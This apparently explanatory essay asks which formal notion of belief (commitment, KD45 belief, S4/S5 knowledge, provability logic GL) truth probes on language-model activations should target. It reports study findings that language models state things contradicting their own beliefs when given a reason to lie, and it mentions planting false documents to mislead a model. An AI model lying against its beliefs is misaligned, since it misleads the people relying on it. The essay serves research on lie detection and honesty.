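# Which formal notion of belief should truth probes for language models target?

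## What a truth probe is and what "the model believes it" can mean

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state as the model processes a sentence and outputs a score for whether the sentence is true. Researchers build probes because a model's words are weak evidence of what it takes to be true. A model may write a falsehood because it lacks the right answer, or it may do so even though its internal state contains the right answer. Papers on probes often describe the score as showing what the model "believes" or "knows", but logicians use axioms to distinguish belief from knowledge. The way researchers build a probe partly determines which of these notions it measures and which it should measure.

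### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a long series of computations called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps within each layer. First, a mechanism called attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. For example, given "New Orleans is in", the model should assign a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "aardvark".

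An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. In large models it has thousands of entries, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) distinguishes beliefs that are active at a given moment from dormant ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the activations would encode the active beliefs, and the weights, the numbers fixed by training, would encode the dormant ones. A probe reads activations, so it can detect only what the model computes while processing a particular sentence in a particular context.

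### How to build a probe

Many later studies follow the method in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark assembled short statements with known truth values, which placed a city in the right or wrong country, translated a Spanish word correctly or incorrectly, or compared two numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They fed each statement to LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activation over the closing full stop. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the activation over the last token can reflect the whole statement. The full stop also works better than the last word. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

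The probe then computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression chooses the w and b that make the human labels most probable. It maximises the sum of y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) over all sentences, with y = 1 for a true sentence and y = 0 for a false one. A simpler method sets w to the average activation of the true sentences minus the average activation of the false ones. Either way, w points along a truth direction, a line in activation space along which true and false sentences separate.

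Suppose activations have only two entries. Two true sentences produce (2, 1) and (3, 3), and two false ones produce (−1, 2) and (0, 0). The class means are (2.5, 2) and (−0.5, 1), and their difference is w = (3, 1). The boundary is set halfway between the means, at (1, 1.5), where w·h = 4.5, so b = −4.5. A new sentence with activation (2, 0.5) gets 6 + 0.5 − 4.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe classes it as true. A sentence at (0, 1) gets −3.5 and a score of 0.03. Doubling w and b would leave every verdict unchanged but raise the first sentence's score from 0.88 to 0.98, so the score can't simply be read as the model's confidence.

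The two methods can disagree about the direction. Logistic regression looks for the widest gap between the classes, and if some other feature overlaps with truth in activation space, it tilts w away from that feature. The tilt helps on data like the training data. As Marks and Tegmark point out, it also means that w no longer lies along the truth direction itself, which is why they prefer the difference of means for locating that direction. (Some probes do without labels altogether.)

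A probe's accuracy on its training topic is weak evidence that it detects truth in general. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness. It reached 82% accuracy on held-out questions from the same set but averaged 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task to about 70%. Marks and Tegmark were concerned that a probe might confuse true text with probable text. The correlation between truth and probability is 0.85 in their plain city statements but −0.63 in the negated versions, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Since the correlation changes sign, a probe that works on both sets cannot be relying on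 probability alone.

A network that learns to predict text has no obvious reason to have a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation, which is that falsehoods tend to occur together. In a corpus of news articles with labelled events, about 2.1% of the event mentions were certainly false. If falsehoods were distributed at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the observed rate was roughly double that. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict the text that follows.

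Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer. Each training sequence contained two subjects with an attribute for each. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. If the number of possible attributes is large, inferring from the first pair whether the sequence is correct or random reduces the loss on the second attribute by H₂(ρ), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. The reduction is largest at ρ = ½, where it equals one bit. The network first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line, by comparing the attribute it had stored with the one in the sequence. But "true" in this experiment means the attribute that the training data most often pairs with the subject. If large models acquire their truth directions in the same way, they would represent a misconception as true when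 most of the training text repeats it.

### One score, three claims

Suppose a probe gives "The city of Toronto is in Canada" a score of 0.97. Someone might conclude that the model is committed to the proposition, meaning that it stores the proposition or can derive it from what it stores, whether or not the proposition is true. They might also conclude that the model believes the sentence and that the belief happens to be true, or that the model knows it. Knowledge has to be true, and on many accounts it also needs good grounds, which rules out lucky guesses.

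The Toronto example can't distinguish these claims, and neither can most of the sentences on which researchers train probes. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that their models were very likely to understand. For such statements, the label, the model's belief and the model's knowledge all coincide, so a probe could fit the labels perfectly while tracking any of the three.

False but plausible sentences make better examples. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked models to name a politician born in New York City. One answer was Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. They kept a wrong answer only if the same model contradicted it when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. Suppose a probe scores the Clinton answer as correct just after the model gives it. The model does not know that Clinton was born in New York City, because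 that is false. It may believe it for the moment, but its stored information and its answer to a direct question commit it to the opposite.

Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers to ordinary trivia and science questions, then applied them to these cases. The probes were poor at separating the models' correct answers from their incorrect ones, but much better at predicting whether a model would later retract its answer. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes read a momentary belief, which can differ both from the facts and from what the model has stored. A failure to transfer to new data, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, alone would not explain these results, because a probe that had learned nothing useful would not predict retractions either. Chalmers suggests that a model has a false belief if it gives the same wrong answer however one asks. In that case, commitment and belief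 agree and only knowledge is missing.

### Boxes, worlds and axioms

Logicians write Bφ for "the model believes that φ" and Kφ for "the model knows that φ", where φ is any statement. They write ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". B and K both behave like the box □, the standard sign for "necessarily". A box in front of a statement usually means that the statement holds in every possible world that has not been ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a yard but cannot see it. The yard could contain a hen and a dog, only a hen, only a dog, or neither. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, so she can rule out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so she knows that there is one. Only one of them contains a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

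Belief works the same way, except that the worlds the believer considers possible may not include the real one. If the clucking comes from a recording and the yard is empty, "there is a hen" is true in every world Zoe considers possible but false in the real world. This cannot happen with knowledge, because the real world is always among the worlds the knower considers possible. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book is the founding text of the field, distinguishes knowledge from belief in this way.

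Possible-worlds notation is useful for probes because it yields axioms, and each axiom describes a property we can look for in a language model. Nothing inside the model needs to resemble a list of worlds.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity (T) | Kφ → φ | Whatever someone knows is true: if Zoe knows that the shop is open, it is open. |
| Consistency (D) | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | No one believes both a statement and its negation: if Zoe believes that the train leaves at nine, she does not also believe that it doesn't. |
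| Positive introspection (4) | Bφ → BBφ | Whoever believes something believes that they believe it: Zoe thinks her keys are in her coat, and believes that this is what she thinks. |
| Negative introspection (5) | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | Whoever does not believe something believes that they do not: Zoe has no belief that it rained in Lima yesterday, and believes that she has none. |
| Distribution axiom | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | Beliefs are closed under believed implications: Zoe believes that the museum is shut if it is Monday, and that it is Monday, so she believes that the museum is shut. |
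| Opinionatedness | Bφ or B¬φ | For every statement, one believes either it or its negation: Zoe would need a view on whether a stranger's pocket holds an even number of coins. |

The introspection and distribution axioms have counterparts with K in place of B. Logicians combine some of these axioms into systems for belief and for knowledge, and the logic of mathematical provability shares a few of them. A probe need not satisfy any of them. For example, the formula σ(w·h + b) can give high scores to both a sentence and its negation. The formula also returns a number between 0 and 1, whereas B either holds or does not, so anyone testing the axioms must either choose a cut-off or work with credences, which are degrees of belief.

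### Lying and being mistaken

The choice of notion matters for detecting lies, because a liar contradicts their own belief, while someone who is mistaken contradicts only the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. For example, a model might wrongly believe that Hillary Clinton was born in New York and say that she was born in Chicago in order to mislead someone. The statement is dishonest even though it is true, so a lie detector should flag it, but a probe for truth would not.

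Ren and colleagues estimated each model's beliefs by asking it a question three times without pressure, adding indirect questions when the answer was yes or no, and recording "no belief" if the answers disagreed. They compared these answers with what the model said under a separate prompt that gave it a reason to lie about the same point. Across 27 models available by early 2025, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to have more correct beliefs but also to contradict them more often under pressure, so a single score could hardly measure both accuracy and honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) had already distinguished the two and noted that a system that makes many statements will sometimes be wrong, but that it might be possible to build one that is completely honest.

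However, the method would record a lie as the model's belief if the model kept up the lie when answering the neutral questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating what the system "believes" to be false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood that it assesses to be true. It acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what the model assesses to be true. Probes might let researchers compare what a model states with what it believes, provided that the probes measure belief.

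Tests of lie detectors do not always check this. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as whatever its ordinary assistant persona says consistently across five samples when it has no incentive to lie. A lie is any answer that contradicts the default belief, including answers in role-play. The evaluation drops every question on which the default belief is false. That makes sense if the aim is to recover what the model demonstrably has right, but it leaves no false beliefs in the test, so a detector of falsehoods would do exactly as well as a detector of lies.

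In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements. They then applied it to false claims that people once accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", while a model played Darwin or another historical figure. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play such characters raised the scores of these outdated claims by only 0.05, although the model stayed in character almost every time they asked who it was. They call "belief" an operational shorthand and allow that their probe may track something related, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

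That caution points to an older dispute over whether a language model can believe anything at all. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief" to set the dispute aside. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour makes sense on the interpretation that it believes it, whether or not it has a mind. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, stresses that this definition is purely a stipulation. Some philosophers hold that being interpretable in this way is all there is to believing, and Chalmers borrows their criterion without endorsing it as a theory of belief. The questions about axioms all still apply, since a quasi-belief can be false and one can ask whether a model's quasi-beliefs are consistent or closed under implication. But quasi-belief is defined by behaviour, while a probe measures activations, so a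 high probe score on a sentence would not show a quasi-belief if it made no difference to anything the model went on to do.

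## Provability, belief and knowledge as three formal systems

Commitment, belief and knowledge each have a standard logic. GL, named after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, describes what a formal system such as arithmetic can prove. It is the closest formal counterpart to commitment, because what a system can prove depends on its axioms, whether or not they are true. KD45 is the usual logic of belief, and S4 and S5 are the usual logics of knowledge. GL is incompatible with the other three, so the four logics are not just stronger and weaker versions of one idea. Adding the consistency axiom of KD45 to GL produces a contradiction.

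### Arrows between worlds

We can compare the logics by representing possible worlds as points, with an arrow from world w to world v if someone in w considers v possible. Logicians call the set of arrows the accessibility relation. The formula □φ is true in w if φ is true in every world that w has an arrow to.

Each axiom then corresponds to a condition on the arrows. Factivity holds for every statement exactly when each world has an arrow to itself, since □φ then requires φ to be true in that world. Consistency holds exactly when at least one arrow leaves each world. If no arrow leaves a world, every statement is trivially true "in every world that an arrow reaches", so someone there would believe every statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these conditions for the axioms of belief and knowledge. In the table, "yes" means that a principle is an axiom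 of the logic or follows from its axioms.

| Principle | GL | KD45 | S4 | S5 | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution axiom | yes | yes | yes | yes | None |
| Factivity | no | no | yes | yes | Each world has an arrow to itself (reflexive) |
| Consistency | no | yes | yes | yes | At least one arrow leaves each world (serial) |
| Positive introspection | yes | yes | yes | yes | If arrows run from u to v and from v to w, one runs from u to w (transitive) |
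| Negative introspection | no | yes | no | yes | If arrows run from u to v and from u to w, one runs from v to w (Euclidean) |
| Löb's axiom: □(□φ → φ) → □φ | yes | no | no | no | Transitive, with no endless chain of arrows (conversely well-founded) |

None of the four includes opinionatedness. All of them have the necessitation rule, by which putting a box in front of a theorem gives another theorem of the same logic. Together with the distribution axiom, this rule implies that people believe every logical consequence of what they believe, an idealisation that philosophers call logical omniscience. The rule does not imply that they know every truth, because it applies only to theorems.

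In KD45, all the arrows from the real world can lead to other worlds. When the recording fools Zoe, the yard is empty in the real world, but the arrows from that world lead to one with only a hen and one with a hen and a dog. Those two worlds have arrows to themselves and to each other, but no arrow leads back to the real world. Logicians allow for false beliefs by no longer requiring each world to have an arrow to itself, and often require only that each has at least one arrow leaving it (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2025, *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics*).

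In S5, every arrow from one world to another is matched by an arrow back, so the worlds fall into groups whose members the knower cannot tell apart. In GL, no world has an arrow to itself, and every chain of arrows ends at a world with no outgoing arrows.

### Why Hintikka accepted S4 but not S5

Hintikka accepted positive introspection for knowledge. He based this on the view that someone who claims to know something commits to keeping that claim whatever they learn later, not on the idea that people can see clearly into their own minds. On this view, arrows lead only to worlds in which the knower knows at least as much as they do now. If Zoe knows that there is a hen, she still knows it in every world that an arrow reaches, so she knows that she knows it.

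The same picture led Hintikka to reject negative introspection. Suppose Zoe does not know that there is a dog in the yard. In one of the worlds she has to consider, she has looked over the fence and seen a dog. An arrow leads to that world because she knows more there, but no arrow leads back because she would then know less. To know that she does not know about the dog, she would have to be ignorant of it in every world an arrow reaches, but in this one she knows about it. On Hintikka's account, people know that they do not know something only if they could not learn it from any further information.

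Hintikka worked with partial descriptions of worlds, so S4 is only the nearest modern match to his view. Timothy Williamson later rejected positive introspection as well, arguing that observation is always slightly inexact. S5 is still popular in computer science and game theory, where researchers often want to model an ideal reasoner with a complete overview of its own information.

### Löb's theorem

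In GL, □φ means that a formal system proves φ. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode formulas and proofs, so Peano arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces Löb's theorem to Leon Henkin's 1952 question about sentences that assert their own provability. Gödel had earlier studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. Löb answered Henkin with the more general result that arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it proves φ.

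The sentence "If arithmetic proves that 7 is even, then 7 is even" is true, because arithmetic does not prove that 7 is even. But arithmetic cannot prove this sentence, although it seems modest enough to prove. By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic proved it, arithmetic would also prove that 7 is even.

Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, states Löb's theorem as a formula. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL captures exactly those facts about arithmetic's own provability that arithmetic can prove and that can be written with only the box and ordinary connectives, such as "not" and "if … then". GL is therefore much better established as an account of provability than the logics of belief and knowledge are as accounts of their subjects.

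Löb's axiom makes it impossible to add factivity to GL. If factivity were an axiom, one could derive a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥, as follows.

1. □⊥ → ⊥. This is factivity with ⊥ in place of φ.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥). This follows from line 1 by necessitation.
3. □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥. This is Löb's axiom with ⊥ in place of φ.
4. □⊥. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊥. This follows from lines 1 and 4.

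Consistency fails for the same reason. Substituting ⊥ for φ gives □⊥ → ¬□¬⊥. Since ¬⊥ is a logical truth, □¬⊥ is a theorem by necessitation, so ¬□⊥ follows. This is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, and the argument continues from line 1 as before. The result is the modal form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which a consistent system that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

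In 1933 Gödel proposed S4 as a calculus of provability, but he saw that its box could not mean proof in a particular formal system (Artemov, 2007, *On Two Models of Provability*). S4 proves □(□φ → φ), which under that reading would imply that the system proves its own consistency.

Everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true of the whole numbers, so □φ → φ describes it correctly. The derivation goes wrong in line 2, where necessitation turns this description into something that the system itself proves. Solovay also found the logic of all true principles of this kind about provability, which, as Artemov reports, consists of the theorems of GL plus factivity, without the rule of necessitation. Mathematicians can therefore assert from outside the system that its theorems are true, although the system cannot prove this.

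The same distinction is useful for language models. Researchers could check a model's commitments against the facts and find them all true, yet the model might still not be committed to its own reliability. GL shows that this combination is possible, but it applies to language models only by analogy, since a model has no official list of axioms or rules of proof.

### Trusting one's own beliefs

By contrast, KD45 proves B(Bφ → φ) for every φ, so a KD45 believer believes of each statement that if they believe it, it is true.

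- Suppose Bφ. Since φ → (Bφ → φ) is a logical truth, anyone who believes φ also believes Bφ → φ.
- Suppose ¬Bφ. By negative introspection, B¬Bφ. Since a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true, ¬Bφ → (Bφ → φ) is a logical truth as well. So the believer again believes Bφ → φ.

For example, Zoe has no belief that it rained in Lima yesterday, and she believes that she has none. She accepts "if I believe that it rained in Lima, then it did" because she thinks the "if" part is false. She can also trust her beliefs wrongly, as when the recording fools her and she believes "if I believe that there is a hen, then there is one", even though that statement is false.

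The first case works in GL too, because a system that proves φ also proves □φ → φ. The second case needs negative introspection, which GL lacks. By Löb's axiom, the system proves □φ → φ only in the first case, when it proves φ.

The logician Raymond Smullyan argued that results about proof can carry over to belief. As Ahrenbach (2024) describes in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Smullyan replaces a mathematical system that proves propositions with a reasoner who believes them. Gödel's sentence "this sentence is not provable" then becomes "you do not believe this sentence".

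Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* presents the parallel as a puzzle. Everyone on an island is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Write k for "the native is a knight" and Bk for "the visitor believes k". The native is a knight exactly if the remark is true, so k ↔ ¬Bk, where ↔ means "if and only if". The visitor knows the island's rules and so believes this equivalence. The visitor also believes everything that follows logically from their beliefs.

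Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if they believe Bp → p for every p. Suppose a native of an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie says to a conceited visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor reasons that if the native were a knave, the remark would be false, so the visitor would come to believe that the native is a knight. Since the visitor assumes that their own beliefs are always true, the native would then be a knight, which is a contradiction. The visitor therefore concludes that the native is a knight. This belief makes the remark false, so the native is a knave. Without the assumption that their beliefs are always true, the visitor would have had no reason to reach this false conclusion.

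Every KD45 believer is conceited in Smullyan's sense. Once they conclude k, positive introspection implies that they believe that they believe k. From k ↔ ¬Bk they also infer that they do not believe k. Holding both beliefs would violate the consistency axiom, so no KD45 believer can believe both that the native made the remark and that the rules of the island hold.

### Agents that can talk about themselves

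On the island, someone else says the awkward sentence, so a KD45 believer can avoid contradiction by doubting the island's rules. Ahrenbach considers agents who can form such sentences in their own language, and argues that S4, S5 and KD45 are all inconsistent for them.

Ahrenbach's proof uses Löb's theorem, but there is a shorter proof. Let ψ be the sentence "this agent does not believe this sentence", and suppose that ψ ↔ ¬Bψ is a theorem of the logic.

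1. Bψ → B¬Bψ. By necessitation and distribution, anyone who believes ψ also believes what ψ is equivalent to.
2. Bψ → BBψ. This is positive introspection.
3. ¬Bψ. Anyone who believed ψ would believe both Bψ and its negation, which consistency forbids.
4. ψ. This follows from line 3, because ψ is equivalent to ¬Bψ.
5. Bψ. This follows from line 4 by necessitation, and it contradicts line 3.

The proof also works with K in place of B, since S4 and S5 have positive introspection and get consistency from factivity. It fails in GL at line 3, because GL has no consistency axiom. In GL, a sentence that asserts its own unprovability is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that the system is consistent. If the system is consistent, that sentence is true and the system cannot prove it.

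The argument depends on having ψ ↔ ¬Bψ as a theorem. Logicians call a sentence like ψ a fixed point, because it is equivalent to a statement about itself. Plain propositional KD45 has no such sentences, since its formulas are finite strings built up from simple letters and so cannot contain themselves. KD45 is also consistent, because all its axioms, and those of S4 and S5, are true in a model with a single world that has an arrow to itself, and no contradiction is true there. In this model everyone believes exactly what is true, so ψ ↔ ¬Bψ is false whatever ψ says. Ahrenbach's argument shows that these logics become inconsistent when fixed points are added, but it does not show that anything is wrong with them as they stand.

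Ahrenbach anticipates this reply and answers that people can reason about self-referential sentences and advanced artificial agents will be able to as well, so a logic without such sentences would not describe either. This is a fair point about agents that reason about their own beliefs in an unrestricted language. Ahrenbach also points out that logicians already use fixed points when they study common knowledge, which they define as something that is true and that everyone knows to be common knowledge. This example is less persuasive, because the definition refers to common knowledge without negating it, and S4 and S5 with common knowledge have models. The problem comes from sentences such as ψ, which are equivalent to the claim that the agent does not believe them.

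To repair the logic, Ahrenbach drops both kinds of introspection as axioms and requires instead that people believe φ only if they consider it possible that they know φ. Knowledge remains factive, because Ahrenbach thinks giving up factivity would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. But the repair fails for knowledge if the language contains fixed points of every kind. A proof that goes back to Richard Montague in 1963 shows this without using introspection or the distribution axiom. Let κ be equivalent to ¬Kκ. By factivity, Kκ implies κ, which implies ¬Kκ, so ¬Kκ is a theorem. Then κ is a theorem, and by necessitation Kκ is a theorem too, which contradicts ¬Kκ. Ahrenbach's logics keep factivity and necessitation, so they would need to exclude κ to be consistent.

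### Belief as a property of sentences

Montague was interested in whether belief should be treated grammatically as an operator or a predicate, a question that also arises for probes. In modal logic, B is an operator, so it attaches to a formula to make a longer formula, as "not" does. One could instead treat belief as a predicate, a property that quoted sentences have or lack, as in "'Toronto is in Canada' is believed".

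A truth probe with a cut-off of 0.5 defines a predicate, because it divides sentences into those that score high and those that do not. Since English can also describe sentences and scores, it can express fixed points, such as "The probe scores this sentence below 0.5." If the probe gives this sentence a score of 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and the probe has classed a falsehood as true. If the probe gives it a lower score, the sentence is true and the probe has missed a truth. The probe still returns a score, but no probe can class every sentence of English correctly, however good its training data.

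Montague's theorem, which is about knowledge, shows that a theory is inconsistent if it contains enough arithmetic to build fixed points and has a predicate that satisfies factivity and necessitation. Richmond Thomason later found a similar result for belief. Perlis's *Languages with Self-Reference II* (1988) lists Thomason's conditions on an agent who believes a suitable theory of arithmetic, with Bel as the belief predicate.

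- Bel α → Bel(Bel α). This is positive introspection.
- Bel(Bel α → α). The agent is conceited in Smullyan's sense.
- Bel α for every logically valid α.
- Bel(α → β) → (Bel α → Bel β). This is the distribution axiom.

An agent who meets all four conditions believes every sentence. KD45 satisfies the operator version of each condition, so if belief is treated as a predicate instead, KD45 describes an agent who believes everything, which its consistency axiom rules out.

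Many logicians preferred operators because of these results. Perlis shows that operators are no safer once the language can state what results from replacing one expression with another inside a formula. The operator version of KD45 is consistent because its language can't express the sentences that cause the inconsistency. Perlis considers this too great a restriction because people constantly talk about changing the words in a sentence, as in "if you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr. Smith', I would have understood you".

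One remedy Perlis explores is to treat belief as provability. "Bel α" then means that α is provable in the agent's own theory, and "Know α" means that α is both believed and true, with some restrictions on the truth predicate. The resulting theory is consistent. Belief satisfies necessitation, distribution and positive introspection, but not Bel α → α. Ordinary statements such as "the cat is on the mat" behave as expected, but some self-referential statements do not.

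A drawback of this remedy is that a provability predicate describes one fixed set of axioms, so it goes out of date as soon as the agent learns something new. Perlis illustrates the general problem with an agent that has exactly two beliefs. If it comes to believe that it has exactly two beliefs, it then has three, and the new one is false. The problem matters for language models because a prompt can change what a model treats as true, so an earlier description of its commitments may no longer be accurate.

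These theorems limit what researchers can demand of a notion of belief, but KD45 can still be a useful target. Probes are tested mostly on sentences about cities, translations and numbers. These sentences do not mention belief or probe scores, so they cannot form the fixed points that the theorems need. KD45 is a coherent target for them, and even for many statements about the model's own beliefs. It stops being coherent if the test includes sentences that deny that the model believes them. Real probes are also unlikely to satisfy all of Thomason's conditions, since one of them requires a high score for every logical truth, however complicated.

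### Why belief can look like knowledge from the inside

KD45 has no knowledge operator, so it cannot express how belief differs from knowledge. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a system with operators for both. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* describes this system as one in which knowledge obeys S4, beliefs are consistent, and three principles connect knowledge and belief.

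- Kφ → Bφ. Whoever knows something believes it.
- Bφ → KBφ and ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ. People always know what they believe and what they do not.
- Bφ → BKφ. Whoever believes something believes that they know it.

The logic of belief that follows from these assumptions is exactly KD45, although Stalnaker assumes neither the distribution axiom nor introspection for belief. The system also yields a definition of belief in terms of knowledge alone:

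Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ

People believe φ exactly when, for all they know, they know φ (Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ). To prove the left-to-right direction, suppose Bφ. Then BKφ, because people who believe something also believe that they know it. Beliefs are consistent, so ¬B¬Kφ. Since people believe whatever they know, ¬K¬Kφ follows. For the other direction, suppose ¬Bφ. Then K¬Bφ, because people know what they do not believe. Knowing φ requires believing it, so they can infer that they do not know φ, which gives K¬Kφ.

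Believers in this system therefore cannot identify their own mistakes. When the recording fools Zoe, she believes that there is a hen and that she knows it, just as she would if a real hen were clucking. She does not know that there is a hen, but she cannot know that she lacks this knowledge without giving up her belief.

True belief does not amount to knowledge in this system either. If Zoe hears the recording while a silent hen sits in the yard, her belief is true, but she cannot rule out a yard with a recording and no hen, so she does not know. The formal counterexample has three worlds. In world 1, φ is true, and arrows lead to world 2, where φ is false, and to world 3, where φ is true. World 2 also has an arrow to world 3, and each world has an arrow to itself. In world 3 the agent knows φ, because the only arrow from world 3 leads back to it. In world 1 the agent therefore considers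 it possible that they know φ, which means they believe it. This belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because world 1 has an arrow to world 2. The axioms leave open what justification a true belief would need to become knowledge.

Stalnaker's system also gives an argument against S5 as the logic of knowledge. Suppose someone believes φ but does not know it. By the strong-belief principle Bφ → BKφ, they believe that they know φ. If negative introspection held for knowledge, they would also know that they do not know φ, and so believe it. They would then have contradictory beliefs, which the consistency axiom forbids. So every belief would be knowledge, and nobody could believe anything false. Stalnaker therefore rejects negative introspection for knowledge.

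The strong-belief principle is the most disputed part of the system. People often believe things that they do not think they know, for example that their lottery ticket will lose. The principle suits a state closer to conviction, and *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* argues that the axioms are too weak to pin down even full subjective certainty. A probe score of 0.7 might reflect a suspicion, which a believer could easily distinguish from knowledge, so Stalnaker's result is relevant mainly to statements that a model treats as settled. The result also concerns what believers can work out for themselves. A researcher examining a model from outside might find differences between its true and false convictions that the model could not report.

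One can also keep S5 for knowledge and give up the strong-belief principle. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues do this, using KD45 for belief and assuming that agents know what they believe and what they don't believe. They show that the arrows for belief then determine the arrows for knowledge. Two worlds are indistinguishable to an agent exactly when the agent has the same beliefs in both. Knowing φ therefore means that φ is true in every possible world where the agent has the same beliefs. This notion of knowledge is very demanding, since a model would know that Toronto is in Canada only if it could not have had the same beliefs in a world where Toronto was somewhere else.

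## Can a reading of a model's internal state guarantee truth?

A factive probe would never give a high score to a false sentence. No probe can meet this standard for ordinary statements about the world, because its only input is the model's activation, and the activation can stay the same while the facts change.

### One activation, two worlds

Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, describes a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that an assassin has just killed Abraham Lincoln. The citizen still believes, with good reason, that Lincoln is President, and thinks he knows it. But he no longer knows it, because it is no longer true, and he has no way of telling that anything is wrong.

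A reading of a language model's internal state cannot guarantee truth about events after its training data end, because those events don't change the model. Suppose a model is trained on newspapers up to the spring of 1865, and a probe gives "Lincoln is President" a score of 0.97 on the day before the assassination. A week later, the weights and the sentence are still the same, so the model computes the same activation and the probe returns 0.97 again, even though the sentence is now false.

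The argument works for any statement φ whose truth depends on the world outside the model.

1. The probe's score depends only on the activation.
2. The activation depends only on the model's weights and the text it is processing.
3. The weights and the text could be the same whether φ is true or false.
4. So any score that φ gets when it is true, it could also get when it is false.

The argument also applies to probes that don't use the formula σ(w·h + b). A much more complicated probe that read every layer at once would still take all its input from inside the model, however much training data it had. To be factive, a probe would have to give high scores only to statements that are true in every possible world where the model has the same activation. This requirement is close to the very demanding notion of knowledge that van Ditmarsch and colleagues derive, with activations in place of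 beliefs.

Because a model's training text comes from the world, its weights usually depend on the facts. If Toronto were not in Canada, people would have written different text and the model would have different weights. This is why probes for truth work as well as they do, but it does not refute step 3, because a guarantee would need the text to match the facts every time. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people control a model's training data and prompts, so they can play the part of Descartes's demon, an imagined spirit that deceives its victim about everything. Anyone who plants enough false documents can give a model the weights it would normally have if a false statement were true.

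Step 3 does not apply to some statements. For example, "Sixty-one is less than seventy-four" is true in every possible world, so there is no second world in which the same score would be wrong. This is little help to someone who does not already know the answer, because a model can get a long multiplication wrong and a probe can then give the wrong product a high score.

Step 3 also doesn't apply to statements about the model's own activations. Whether the first entry of an activation is positive depends on nothing outside the model, so a probe could always get this right. But a probe that has to class every sentence as true or false can't always be right, even about statements of this kind. It will be wrong about "This probe scores this sentence as false" whichever answer it gives, as with the earlier sentence about scores below 0.5.

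This sentence does not rule out factivity by itself, because a probe could score it as false and so miss a truth without ever scoring a falsehood as true. The error matters little in practice, because nobody needs a probe to score such sentences, and a probe that is allowed to give no score can avoid it. Ordinary errors on unfamiliar kinds of task, like those Liu and colleagues found, matter far more.

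### Knowledge as a mental state

Many philosophers treat knowledge as belief plus further conditions, including truth, which lies outside the mind. Williamson argues instead that knowing is itself a mental state. Since knowing is factive, meaning that only truths can be known, his view might seem to make a factive probe possible after all. If knowledge is in the mind, a sufficiently good reading of the mind should find it.

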